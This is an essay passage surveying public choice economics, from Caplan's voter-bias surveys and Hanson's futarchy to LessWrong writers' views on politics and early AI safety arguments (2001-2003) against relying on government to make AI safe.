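Those data come mainly from the *Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy* (1996), by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. In July and early August, interviewers telephoned 1,511 randomly selected adults and 250 economists and asked both groups many of the same questions. The economists all had doctorates, worked full time as economists and counted domestic economic policy among their specialties. The margin of error was 3 percentage points for the public and 7 for the economists. Pollsters had often surveyed each group before but had rarely asked both the same questions at the same time.

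Caplan sorts the disagreements into four biases. Anti-market bias is a tendency to underestimate how well markets work, and anti-foreign bias a tendency to underestimate the benefits of dealing with foreigners. People with make-work bias judge an economy by how many jobs it has instead of how much it produces, so they see saving labor as a danger. People with pessimistic bias think economic conditions are worse than they are. The gaps are very large:

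| Bias | Answer | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-market | Oil companies' pursuit of profit, more than supply and demand, raised gasoline prices | 73% | 8% |
| Anti-market | High business profits are a major reason the economy isn't doing better | 46% | 4% |
| Anti-foreign | Companies sending jobs overseas are a major reason | 68% | 6% |
| Anti-foreign | High spending on foreign aid is a major reason | 66% | 1% |
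| Make-work | Companies downsizing is a major reason | 59% | 5% |
| Make-work | Technology displacing workers is a major reason | 46% | 2% |
| Pessimistic | Average family incomes fell behind the cost of living over the past 20 years | 70% | 22% |
| Pessimistic | The average American's living standard will rise over the next five years | 24% | 50% |

The economists were thinking of the long run when they answered the question about downsizing, though their answers may sound heartless. In 1800 it took nearly 95 of every 100 Americans to feed the country, and two centuries later it took three. The people who no longer farmed went on to make nearly everything else Americans now buy.

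Not every answer fits the pattern of public bias against markets. The public was more likely than the economists to call excessive regulation of business a major reason for the economy's troubles, by 42 percent to 23. Caplan concedes that this counts against him "to a degree", but points to other polls in which people complain about regulation in general and then support minimum wages, farm subsidies and drug testing. In *A Deeper Look at Economic Bias*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he compared how the two groups rated 18 possible economic problems and found a correlation of 0.30, which means they agree a little about which problems are bigger, even though they disagree about how big most of them are.

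Caplan tested the objection that economists like markets because markets have been good to them. Economists were richer than the public and had safer jobs, and about 95 percent of them were men. For each of 37 questions, he estimated how answers varied with income, job security, past and expected income growth, race, age, sex, party, ideology, education and being an economist. He then calculated what an average member of the public would say after getting a doctorate in economics, with income, politics and other circumstances unchanged. He calls this imaginary group the Enlightened Public.

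On foreign aid, for example, he scored the answers from 0 (not a reason for the economy's troubles) to 2 (a major reason). The public averaged 1.53, economists 0.14 and the Enlightened Public 0.28, so the imaginary doctorate closes nine-tenths of the gap with economists. About 0.2 of the fall comes from the extra schooling that any doctorate would bring, and about 1.0 from being an economist.

Caplan estimates that self-interest and ideology explain at most 20 percent of the disagreement between economists and the public across all the questions. Ideology doesn't help explain it, because allowing for politics makes the gap slightly larger, as Caplan (2002) reports in *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*. The economists surveyed were nearly twice as likely to be Democrats as Republicans, and they were friendlier to markets than the public despite being slightly to its left.

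### Right but ignored, or wrong but heeded

In *Mises, Bastiat, Public Opinion, and Public Choice* (2005), Caplan and Edward Stringham contrast this account with the usual public choice theory, in which voters are "right, but ignored" because politicians serve special interests without voters' knowledge. Caplan and Stringham think voters are "wrong, but heeded", a view they credit to the earlier free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Frédéric Bastiat.

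A senator who votes for a tariff may be doing what voters want. In the usual theory, a tariff on imported oranges survives because it costs each buyer only pennies, which implies that buyers would object if they knew about it. But in a 2002 poll that Caplan cites, 50 percent of Americans thought tariffs were necessary to protect jobs, and only 38 percent sympathized with getting rid of them. That was the best result for free trade since the pollsters began asking. In 1977, the split was 66 percent to 18.

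If voters want bad policies and get them, capture explains less than Stigler thought, but it still explains something. Voters' general fondness for tariffs doesn't explain why orange growers got one and some other industry didn't, and the growers' lobbyists may well have made the difference. Bastiat thought that interest groups get what they want by first persuading the public. But most people have no opinion for a politician to follow on many rules, such as Stigler's truck weight limits. Caplan's theory is most useful for explaining the broad direction of policy on subjects that people feel strongly about, while capture probably explains more of the details.

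The two theories also imply different remedies. Exposing lobbyists and making officials more accountable helps if officials are ignoring voters who are right. But if officials are following voters who are wrong, more accountability can make policy worse, and an official who quietly ignores public opinion may benefit everyone. Someone who distrusts government for both reasons needs to say which problem is bigger in the case at hand.

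In a shorter version of his book, published under the same title, Caplan concludes that society should rely less on democracy and more on markets, not that experts should rule. He grants that democracies are far better than dictatorships, but thinks this is the wrong comparison, because a country can also leave decisions to private choice, as most democracies now do with religion. He compares democracy and markets to two mechanics. If one of them drinks on the job, you should give more of your business to the other, whatever you already thought of the other's work. By this reasoning, even economists should favor markets more than they do, since they have overrated democracy.

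Caplan admits that he adds little to the debate about how good markets are. His argument is weakest where economists find market failures. A factory owner who believes his smoke is harmless loses almost nothing if he is wrong, because other people breathe most of it. He can keep comfortable beliefs for the same reason a voter can. Moving a decision from politics to the market makes people more careful only if the people deciding suffer the consequences of their mistakes.

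### Whether economists are a fair benchmark

Caplan has to assume that the economists are right in order to call the public biased. He argues that we normally trust experts over laymen, in fields from car repair to mathematics, and that anyone who makes an exception for economists should explain why. The usual reasons for distrusting economists are that they are rich and that they are right-wing, and he thinks the survey rules out both.

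Caplan's calculation doesn't rule out other explanations for economists' views as thoroughly as he suggests. He writes that economists who drive taxis think like other economists, but the pollsters interviewed only people who worked full time as economists. Nearly all of them had high incomes, so Caplan had to infer what a poorly paid economist would think, mostly from how income affects everyone else's answers. His method also can't separate the effect of what economists know from the effect of what kind of people become economists. If students who already like markets are more likely to choose the subject, the calculation counts opinions they held before university as effects of their doctorates.

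In *What Makes People Think like Economists?*, Caplan (2001) shows that noneconomists think more like economists if they are well educated, but not if they are rich or conservative. More education moved people in the same direction as economic training on 19 of the 37 questions, and in the opposite direction on only two. He allows that schools might simply be brainwashing people, but thinks it more likely that educated people know more.

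Experience may explain part of the gap. In *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (1997), Robert Blendon and his co-authors, who first wrote up the survey, note that people's sense of their own economic situation didn't match the official statistics. About two-thirds of the economists said their family's income had outpaced the cost of living over the previous five years, but only 14 percent of the public did. About one in six members of the public had lost a job in a layoff during that time, compared with one in a hundred economists. Caplan adjusts for income growth and worry about losing a job, but not for past layoffs. His adjustments made the disagreement about the current state of the economy statistically insignificant, but the disagreement on most other questions remained large.

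The strongest evidence against the public doesn't depend on economists' opinions. In another survey that Caplan uses, people had to pick the two largest items of federal spending from a list of six. Foreign aid was the most popular choice, with 41 percent, although it made up 1.2 percent of the 1993 budget. Only 14 percent chose Social Security, the largest item at 21.6 percent. The errors lean in a particular direction, with people overestimating foreign aid and underestimating Social Security.

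In the Overcoming Bias post *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?*, Robin Hanson questioned whether the public's errors about economics should be called biases. He defines a bias as an error that a person could avoid with little effort. If people made these errors only because they didn't know economics, he would call them "correlated errors". But he wasn't convinced that ignorance was the main cause, because the public treats economists so differently from physicists.

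Later research supports his doubt. The economists Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared the answers of experts and the public to 19 questions and found an average gap of 35 percentage points, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. Econlife's *The Importance of Economic Opinion* reports that the public's average answer "barely budged" when the researchers told people that the experts disagreed with them. People who were merely uninformed should have changed their answers more.

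Another possible reason, besides stubbornness, is that the public didn't trust the assumptions behind the economists' answers, as Sapienza and Zingales suspected. The gap was especially wide, at 70 points, on a question about a carbon tax. An economist can favor such a tax on the assumption that the government will design it well and spend the money sensibly. Someone who doubts that will answer differently, and the doubt is arguably more consistent with public choice theory than the economist's assumption.

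### Competition and argument among voters

Wittman objects to the idea of democratic failure. He argues that politicians compete for votes much as companies compete for customers, and that a long-serving incumbent may keep winning for the same reason that the winner of the last footrace is likely to win the next. In his view, anyone who says democracy fails must assume that voters are extremely stupid, that competition is seriously lacking, or that political bargains are too costly to strike. He expected economists to find all three assumptions embarrassing. Caplan agrees with him about competition and bargaining but accepts the assumption about voters, noting that Wittman offers little evidence against it.

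Democracy could still work if voters can judge the results of policy without understanding it. They can reelect a government when times are good and vote it out when times are bad, which gives politicians a reason to find out what works. Caplan replies that this fails if voters don't know who is responsible. If they blame the president for unemployment, an opposing party that controls Congress can gain by blocking a recovery. The problem is less serious where a single party clearly governs.

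In their article *Analytical Democratic Theory* (2022), Henry Farrell, Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg draw on the psychology of reasoning to argue that critics such as Caplan have inferred too quickly that biased individuals make bad group decisions. People who reason alone mostly look for arguments that support what they already believe, but they are much better at finding flaws in other people's arguments. For instance, most people fail a well-known logic puzzle about four cards when they try it alone, while small groups that discuss it usually solve it, because anyone who sees the answer can show the others why it is right. Under suitable conditions, a group whose members disagree can therefore reach better conclusions than most of them would alone. Farrell and his colleagues don't think this happens automatically, and they also criticize theorists who put too much faith in the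 wisdom of crowds.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks biased people can't govern themselves. It is less clear that it answers Caplan, whose voters don't need to win the argument. A voter who hears an excellent case for free trade and ignores it still loses only a tenth of a cent. On a five-person committee, however, one vote often decides the matter. Group reasoning should therefore work better in committees, courts and perhaps legislatures than in a national electorate. How much of the benefit reaches ordinary voters through parties and newspapers is an open question.

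### Sympathetic voters and biased officials

The estimate of a tenth of a cent also depends on the voter being selfish. In the example above, a voter who cared about strangers' losses even 1 percent as much as his own would value the expected damage from a careless vote at about $1,000, enough to justify spending a weekend studying the candidates' economic plans. Kindness might therefore make people vote more carefully.

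Jordan Lofthouse of the Mercatus Center, by contrast, argues in *Humanomics and Rational Irrationality* (2026) that moral feelings probably make all four biases worse, combining Caplan's theory with Adam Smith's writings on sympathy. Voters feel for the worker who loses a job when a factory moves abroad, so they see the company's profit as cruelty and want the government to save the job. They sympathize more easily with fellow citizens than with the foreigner who would have got the work. Hardship close to home also makes a stronger impression than slow improvement everywhere else, which feeds pessimism.

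Lofthouse presents this as theory and asks others to test it. The argument is plausible for make-work bias, since a laid-off neighbor is much easier to picture than thousands of slightly richer customers. It is less convincing for anti-foreign bias, because people can also sympathize with foreigners. A photograph of a refugee child, for example, may make voters more generous.

Other researchers have extended the study of bias from voters to the people who govern them. In *Behavioral Public Choice and the Law* (2015), Gary Lucas and Slaviša Tasić define behavioral public choice as the study of irrationality among political actors. The field grew out of behavioral economics, whose researchers had documented consumers' mistakes and often recommended that government correct them. Lucas and Tasić point out that voters, politicians and bureaucrats have the same kinds of minds as consumers but less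 reason to be careful, because other people bear most of the harm from their decisions.

They use climate policy as an example of how this affects a country's laws. Many economists consider a carbon tax the cheapest way to cut emissions, but in one poll only 29 percent of American adults supported it, while more than 60 percent supported regulating power plants and requiring more efficient cars. Those rules cost money too, but the cost is harder to see. A politician who knows this has a reason to pick the more expensive policy, even if he understands the economics himself.

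Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi look at regulators in *Behavioral Public Choice* (2015). They cite a case in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, criticized the US Environmental Protection Agency over a cleanup of an unoccupied swamp that was intended to protect children who might eat the dirt. They say the agency gives a risk to one hypothetical person the same weight as a current risk to a large population. They also think the Food and Drug Administration focuses more on the harm a new drug might do than on the good, as people commonly do with losses and gains.

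Fear of blame would produce the same caution at the Food and Drug Administration as bias would, so we can't tell from the caution alone whether officials are biased or protecting their careers. The remedy depends on which it is. A biased official might improve with better training or a rule that requires staff to count the lives a drug would save, while one who fears blame needs protection from the people who will blame him.

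Officials are not necessarily as careless as voters. Caplan's argument about voters depends partly on the tiny chance that one vote will matter, which doesn't apply to an official who can order a cleanup and see it happen. As with voters, other people bear the consequences of officials' mistakes. But a legislature can have auditors check officials' work and can tie their careers to the results, which it can't do for 100 million voters.

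## How Overcoming Bias and LessWrong adapted the economists' case

Caplan's argument about irrational voters reached the rationalists partly through Robin Hanson, who hadn't believed it at first. In June 2009 Caplan recalled on Econlib that Hanson had come to George Mason ten years earlier as a hard-line rational-choice theorist who insisted on "a story without fools" for everything in politics. After a couple of years of arguing about voters, Hanson "pulled a virtual 180". A paper that Hanson drafted in September 2000 supports this account, since it cites Caplan for the idea that voters prefer some irrational beliefs.

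Hanson, Yudkowsky and later Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote for LessWrong before starting his own blog, broadened the economists' arguments. A reader of all three could conclude that officials serve themselves, that politics damages people's thinking, or that institutions of every kind get stuck in arrangements nobody wants. Only the first is public choice theory proper. The three beliefs are easy to confuse because each seems like a reason to keep away from government.

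### Politics as a contest for status

Hanson's 2008 post *Politics isn't about Policy* lists 14 activities that he thought people misunderstand. According to the list, medicine isn't about health and school isn't about learning. He meant that people usually name one purpose for an activity when a different purpose drives it more.

Hanson pointed out that high school students elect class presidents with little idea of which policies a class president could influence. The vote settles which groups in the school have higher status. If an athlete wins, athletes gain status, and you gain status if your girlfriend's brother wins. Hanson thought adults vote in much the same way and treat a candidate's policies mainly as clues to the candidate's character and friends. When they do care about a policy itself, they mostly care about who will get more respect. They want nationalized medicine so that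 poor sick people will feel cared for, and deregulation as a sign of respect for hardworking businesspeople.

Downs's voters would like good policy but don't find it worth studying, and Caplan's hold false beliefs because they enjoy them. In Hanson's account, people don't vote to get good policy, so giving them better information wouldn't change much. Hanson used this to explain why so few people are interested in reforms that would produce better-informed policies.

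Hanson's theory is hard to test, because one can describe almost any law as a sign of respect for somebody. A fair test needs a case where showing respect doesn't produce results, such as a program that honors the poor but turns out not to help them. If voters lose interest once they learn that it doesn't work, they cared about what the policy did. Sapienza and Zingales found that people hardly changed their answers when they heard what economists thought. That fits Hanson's theory, but it fits distrust of economists just as well.

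Hanson's politicians are closer to those of public choice theory, since they respond to incentives. In the passage that pleased Caplan in 2009, Hanson wrote that politicians want to get credit for appearing to do what voters like and avoid blame for the rest. Changing how things look is usually easier than doing something everyone likes. He thought this helped explain why laws are so complicated, since a complicated law gives politicians more chances to take credit and shift blame.

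In a later post, *My Hopes For Rationality*, Hanson admits that when he wrote about politics and policy, he didn't know how many others had reached the same ideas before him. The people he names include Machiavelli, Hume, Marx and Weber, but not Buchanan.

### Stricter rules for firms, newcomers and machines

Hanson also looked for popular preferences in the law itself. In *Regulatory Bias* (2011), he noted that a tiny diner that serves lunch to ten people has to follow a huge book of rules, while few rules apply to someone who cooks a holiday meal for twenty at home. European privacy law was similarly strict about how companies store emails and relaxed about how individuals do. He thought regulation generally favors individuals over firms, unpaid exchange over paid, natural chemicals over artificial ones, old practices over new, human control over machine control, locals over foreigners,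 and nonprofits over businesses.

Hanson conceded that clever people can justify each of these double standards. But most people support them without being able to say why, so those justifications probably aren't why the rules exist. Some of his evidence came from his own students, and Caplan quoted it in *Big Business and Regulatory Double Standards*. Hanson asked them why rules about trash are weaker for homes than for firms. Some said that households care about the environment and don't need rules, while others said that households would rebel and throw their trash in the woods.

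In Econlib's *Hanson on Regulatory Bias*, Caplan noted that the list overlaps with the anti-market, anti-foreign and make-work biases he identifies in voters. Stigler and Peltzman's theory of regulatory capture fits the list less well. Capture could explain why the law favors old practices, since existing firms want to keep newcomers out, and why it favors locals over foreigners. It doesn't easily explain why large companies face stricter rules than households, which have no lobby to seek leniency for dinner parties. Hanson and Caplan explain that difference by voters' biases.

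But people often can't explain a rule that has a good reason behind it. One reader replied that dinner guests can sue a host who negligently poisons them, so the law covers home kitchens after the fact. Another pointed out that almost everyone has eaten at a restaurant they knew nothing about, and that inspection lets them trust it. As in the used-car problem, the cook knows the state of the kitchen and the customer doesn't. A restaurant also feeds many more people in a year than a home cook does. Hanson showed that the public's reasons are weak, which is some evidence that nobody weighed the rules carefully. To show that the rules are bad, he would have had to compare the illnesses they prevent with what they cost.

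### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Hanson had proposed betting markets as a remedy years before these posts. Early in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), he summarized the public choice case against government intervention, including rent-seeking and voters' weak incentives to inform themselves. He also gave the reply of democracy's defenders, that these problems seem manageable in practice. He didn't take a side, because he thought that whichever was right, the arguments were too complex for ordinary citizens to evaluate, so they needed a better source of answers.

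Futarchy is Robin Hanson's proposed form of government based on prediction markets. Voters would still set the goals by electing representatives who define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would choose policies by betting on which ones will raise that measure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country is thinking of scrapping all its tariffs:

1. The legislature has already defined welfare as a number between 0 and 1. It might combine national income with lifespan, leisure and the state of the environment.
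2. Two markets open. Both trade a contract that will pay one dollar times the welfare number, once officials have measured it. The first market cancels every trade and refunds everyone unless the tariffs go. The second does the same unless the tariffs stay.
3. The price settles at 56 cents in the first market and 53 cents in the second. Traders therefore expect welfare of 0.56 without tariffs and 0.53 with them.
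4. If the gap is clear, the proposal becomes law. In a similar scheme for firing chief executives, Hanson suggested that a gap might count as clear if buyers in one market offered more than sellers in the other were asking for 90 percent of a week.
5. Everyone in the second market gets their money back. The others wait. If welfare comes out at 0.60, someone who bought at 56 cents makes 4 cents on each contract, and if it comes out at 0.50 they lose 6 cents.

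The refunds make the prices informative. Let q be the price in the first market, p the chance that the tariffs are removed, and E the welfare a trader expects if they are. The trader's expected profit on each contract is p(E − q), which is positive whenever E is above q, however small p is. Traders therefore don't need to guess whether the proposal will pass, and they keep buying until the price reaches the welfare they expect.

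Caplan estimates that voting on false beliefs about foreign trade costs a nationalist who enjoys them a tenth of a cent. In a betting market, someone who buys 10,000 contracts at 56 cents each because of a pleasing belief loses $600 if the contracts pay out 50 cents. People who don't know much about trade would soon learn to stay out or run out of money to bet.

Hanson collected evidence that such markets forecast well. Betting markets on American presidential elections beat major opinion polls in 451 out of 596 comparisons, and a market inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. Orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts for Florida. But all of these forecasts could be checked fairly soon, while futarchy depends on long-term forecasts for an entire country. Hanson listed long-term movements in overall prices among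 the main possible exceptions to the markets' good record, and he knew of no study that compared markets directly with academic-style institutions.

Futarchy also has political problems. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), considered measuring success by asking people how happy they are, and noted that the government's opponents might say they were unhappy to make a point. National income is harder to manipulate that way. Interest groups could still lobby over what the measure includes and how much weight each part gets. Hanson suggested that a country could placate groups powerful enough to overthrow the government by giving more weight to outcomes they favor. This would at least make the favor public, but lobbying would continue. Tyler Cowen doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily.

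Hanson called his approach engineering and wrote that an engineer will happily work on an idea with a five percent chance of success if the benefit of success would be thirty times the cost of trying. He insisted that futarchy was neutral and could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters wanted and what speculators thought would work. His position differed from that of the George Mason economists Kling described, who already expected government to do worse.

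Hanson came close to one real trial of his ideas when he helped design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have forecast events in the Middle East under different American policies. Critics called it "terrorism futures", and it was cancelled in July 2003. That is roughly the reaction one would expect if politics is mostly about status and symbols. Hanson now says he can't be very optimistic that people will adopt such institutions because they want to be more rational. He hopes instead that some region will try futarchy more or less by chance and do well.

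In September 2000, two months after Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, Hanson thanked him for comments on the first draft, along with Buchanan, Caplan and Bostrom. The acknowledgment doesn't show how much of the paper Yudkowsky read or what he thought of it, but he had evidently come across at least one George Mason economist's criticisms of democracy six years before he and Hanson shared a blog.

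### Regulation as a side effect of war

Hanson's most recent account of regulation moves even further from public choice. *Why Excess Regulation?* (Hanson 2026) compares social systems by how fast they find and adopt better ways of doing things. Competing businesses do this quickly and governments slowly. Yet governments strongly influence business, while people try to suppress business's influence over government as "corruption". Hanson thinks it is generally bad for slow systems to steer fast ones.

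He explains the arrangement historically. Empires did better in war when they could tax and draft people without interference from below, and courts worked better when the parties to a dispute couldn't sway them. Later, states merged local cultures into national ones to win more support for their wars. People who feel they belong to one community like to regulate each other's behavior, as foragers did in their bands, and now they had a national government to do it with, which produced excess regulation as a by-product.

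Hanson almost reverses the usual worry about capture. Stigler's readers fear that firms have too much influence over the state, while Hanson suggests that societies would adapt better if firms and the state influenced each other more equally. His account doesn't involve anyone protecting a budget or doing favors for an industry.

Whether the fast system's speed helps depends on what it is adapting to. A factory may find a cheaper way to dump its waste long before anyone writes a rule against it, and its speed then makes the problem worse. One reader replied similarly that regulation can't restrain the harm businesses do if businesses can push the regulators around. Hanson says that most specific regulations "seem" to him worse than the private alternatives that would probably arise without them. He gives no examples, so a reader with a different impression has little reason to change it.

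### Yudkowsky's rules for arguing about politics

Yudkowsky's best-known posts on the subject are about how people argue. He published "Politics is the Mind-Killer" on February 18, 2007, "Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided" on March 3 and "Blue or Green on Regulation?" on March 15.

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people evolved in small groups where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get them killed, so they treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument on their own side and attacking all the others. His modest advice is that people teaching rationality should avoid examples from current politics and, if the point really is political, use Louis XVI. He complains about a standard artificial intelligence exercise that asks whether Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, is a pacifist, because Republican students would think about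 the insult instead of the logic.

He also wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". He called politics an important domain where individuals should apply their rationality, but a terrible place to learn it. The post does not discuss whether governments work well. Its title became much better known than its qualifications, and LessWrong users have been disputing it ever since. One responded in 2012 with a post called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer", and another asked in 2019 whether the phrase had itself been a mind-killer.

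Public choice appears more directly in *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*. Hanson had proposed shops that could sell banned products. He had worked on product bans for years, and they were one of the four puzzles in his 1998 dissertation. Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments for the shops, including "the career incentive of bureaucrats to prohibit everything" and the fact that legislators are as biased as anyone else. The first is the economists' argument about blame, stated more strongly than most of them would state it, and the second is close to Buchanan's principle that people don't improve when they enter office.

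But Yudkowsky then said that if the shops opened, some poor, honest mother of five would buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis and die. He meant this as a prediction that supporters of the shops should accept too, though some readers took it as an argument for regulation. The evidence on a question of fact, such as whether life on Earth evolved, should point mostly one way, but a policy has many consequences, and there is no reason why they should all be good or all be bad.

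Yudkowsky sharply criticized libertarians who say that the mother would deserve her death for ignoring the warning labels. They avoid admitting that their policy does harm by deciding that her death doesn't count. People on the other side do the same when they assume that regulators can learn to choose rationally in consumers' interests. Yudkowsky thought a tough-minded supporter of the shops would say that she didn't deserve to die, but that the shops should stay open because a cost-benefit calculation favored them. He never does that calculation, so although readers learned to admit the harms of their side's policy, they could still rely on their old guess about which side it would favor.

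He went further in the post on regulation, summarized in *[SEQ RERUN] Blue or Green on Regulation?*. He asks readers to imagine that both sides are mostly right about the harm the other would do: free markets would crush many people who didn't deserve it, and regulators are "fallible humans with poor incentives, whacking on delicately balanced forces with a sledgehammer". He concludes that people should estimate the right level of regulation in each case, much as Buchanan had asked economists to do.

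### Bad outcomes without villains

Scott Alexander argued for some regulation at greater length in his *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, written around 2012. When he reposted it in 2017, he said it no longer completely reflected his views. Its best-known passage describes a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, none makes a profit. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm installs one, each earns $700 a month.

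Then one owner disconnects his filter. His waste costs him only $1, so he now earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice that each of them would also gain $299 by disconnecting, whatever the rest do. If they all disconnect, they are back to earning nothing. They could sign a contract, but each would prefer to be the only one who didn't sign. Alexander concluded that a rule requiring filters could make every owner better off, including those who would disconnect theirs if they could.

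A public choice economist would ask who writes the rule. The company that makes the filters might persuade the regulator to require a needlessly fancy model. If that model cost $900 a month, each farm would still earn $100 instead of nothing, but at any price above $1,000 the farmers would be better off with the dirty lake.

Alexander used the fish farms again in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), probably the most influential essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He took Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices, from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" and made him a symbol of any competition in which people must give up something they value or lose to those who will. A factory owner who would like to pay better wages can't if his competitors don't. Two countries that would both rather spend on health care each buy weapons because the other does.

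Alexander includes Congress in his list of examples. A member who brings money home to the district wins reelection, even if the country would be better off with none of these projects, much as in Tullock's story about farmers and roads. But Alexander treats Congress as just one of many trapped institutions. Governments can free people from some of these traps by enforcing rules, but are caught in others themselves. He didn't expect better government to be enough in the end, and hoped for a superintelligent AI that shared human values and could stop the competition altogether.

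In his short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky tries to explain such failures more systematically. He sorts his explanations, which he calls "Moloch's toolbox", into three kinds. Sometimes the people who make a decision gain little by making it well. Sometimes they can't get reliable information from those who have it, as when buying a used car. And sometimes no one can do better by changing alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, although everyone would be better off if they all changed together.

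The last kind affects private investors as much as voters. A new company usually needs money from several investors in turn. An early investor may like a founder but turn her down because he expects later investors not to like her, in which case the company would run out of money and he would lose his investment. The later investors may be reasoning the same way about each other. Voters do this when they abandon a candidate they like because they think nobody else will vote for her.

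Yudkowsky's main example of a decision-maker with too little to gain is a public body, the Bank of Japan. Economists had been saying on their blogs for years that the bank was creating too little money and holding back the Japanese economy. In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky considers whether an amateur could reasonably side with them against the bank. The bank might have had good reasons for its policy, such as an aging population that made growth impossible or government debt that made even slight inflation too dangerous.

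Yudkowsky decided that the bloggers were right about the Bank of Japan. If a company's shares are priced too high, anyone who knows it can profit by betting against them, and those bets push the price down, which is a reason to trust the price. Nobody could make a fortune by correcting the Bank of Japan, and its board members didn't get rich if the economy recovered, so there was much less reason to assume that they were right. Under a new governor in 2013, the bank did create far more money, and Yudkowsky took the growth that followed as support for his view. The support is weak, because growth fell almost to zero the next year, after a rise in the sales tax. His point about incentives doesn't depend on that growth, but weak incentives only make a mistake possible, so he still needed the economists to tell him that the bank had made one.

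In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky writes that people usually find out that something like American health care is broken by "reading economists who blog" and listening to their friends, not by working it out from theory. He also warns that someone who sees the same failure everywhere might as well be blind. The theory helps explain a failure that someone has already found, but it is much easier to misuse when people rely on it to find failures.

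### What each belief implies about government

Suppose a researcher who believes that officials serve themselves is deciding whether to approach a government about a dangerous new product. She should ask who would gain from a rule, who would lose, and whom the public would blame if things went wrong. The answers might persuade her to stay away, but they might also persuade her to go, because if only the manufacturers turn up, the rule will probably suit them.

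If politics damages thinking, a person who deals with a government agency might become partisan and start treating her arguments as soldiers, even if the agency is excellent. This risk is a better reason to avoid a televised debate than a meeting with engineers who are drafting a technical standard. It also applies to people who argue against government, including on blogs.

If she believes that all institutions get stuck, she has no special reason to distrust government. The manufacturers may be caught in a race that none of them likes, and the charity she would otherwise work for may be doing whatever impresses its donors. Buchanan's question, "in comparison with what?", becomes harder to answer because every alternative has the same problem. In a case like the fish farms, she may conclude that only a government can help.

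Some readers opposed regulation for a reason unrelated to the economists' case. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Blue or Green on Regulation?* wrote that his first reaction to the post was that any attempt to regulate must make things worse. He then realized that he opposed regulation because he thought it was immoral to initiate force, and that he would have opposed it even if it worked.

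## The early AI safety case against relying on government, 2001 to 2013

Yudkowsky first explained at length why the Singularity Institute shouldn't count on government to make AI safe when the institute was eleven months old. He and his colleagues added to his reasons over the next twelve years, in mailing list arguments, a book chapter and a small historical inquiry. They wrote a little about what officials want, which is the main subject of public choice economics, but mostly about what officials know and how fast they can act. Some of them thought officials' selfishness would help.

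### Rules that sound right

Yudkowsky (2001) argued in the design proposal *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a superhuman AI would be safe only if it wanted to be benevolent, as a kind person does. He called such a system a Friendly AI. Restraints might work for a while, but he thought it unwise to assume that people could hold back a mind much smarter than their own.

Most people who worried about dangerous AI thought of restraints first, often Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that no robot can break. Every mandatory design feature Yudkowsky had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable", "nonremovable" or something similar. He thought people find such absolutes satisfying and would see the features that made his own design safe as loopholes. For example, his AI could rewrite its own code, and it would treat its programmers' statements about morality as evidence that might be mistaken. A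 legislator would probably want to ban both features. He expected any AI regulation from Congress to be "completely unworkable".

Even legislators who picked the right theory would have trouble enforcing it. Guidelines for nanotechnology recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector could check that fairly easily, but no inspector could tell whether programmers had been honest with themselves about the moral beliefs they were giving an AI. Yudkowsky compared a law requiring such honesty to one requiring programmers to write code in separate modules. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular.

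He also considered a review board of eminent scientists. The board could do some good even if it understood the subject less well than the average researcher, as long as it was more competent than at least one leading project. But it would also impose its ideas on all the better projects, and he expected that to cause too much chaos. He preferred to trust the projects, because the most advanced ones would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to solve the safety problem.

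In the same work he says this would be true only for a time, because faster computers make it easier to build an AI but no easier to build a safe one. Eventually people who weren't bright enough to make an AI safe would be able to build one anyway, and with enough computing power somebody might do it by accident. Some leading projects would then be less competent than a decent review board, which was his condition for a board to be useful. His answer was to build a Friendly AI before that happened.

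Yudkowsky was even more skeptical of a ban. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had proposed in 2000 that humanity give up AI and some other technologies. Yudkowsky, who would support an international treaty two decades later, wrote that there was no "we" who could make that decision. He argued that even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, computers would keep getting faster. AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". In the meantime, the ban would give the lead to people who cared less about safety. He suggested that anyone who thought a worldwide ban was feasible try banning nuclear weapons first.

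Yudkowsky recommended "selective support," which meant speeding up the technology you would like to see first. Unlike a law, this does some good before its supporters have any political power.

In this account, Congress fails mainly because it doesn't understand the problem. The account includes no officials who protect budgets or do favors for an industry, though Yudkowsky did worry that political influence would replace free argument about which theory of AI was right. He conceded that it might be possible to teach Congress, but he wanted to see that happen before making plans that depended on it.

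### Hibbard's case for a public movement

On May 9, 2003, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had written a book on superintelligent machines, posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to Yudkowsky's mailing list SL4 and to another list on AI. In it, Hibbard (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a "fundamental error".

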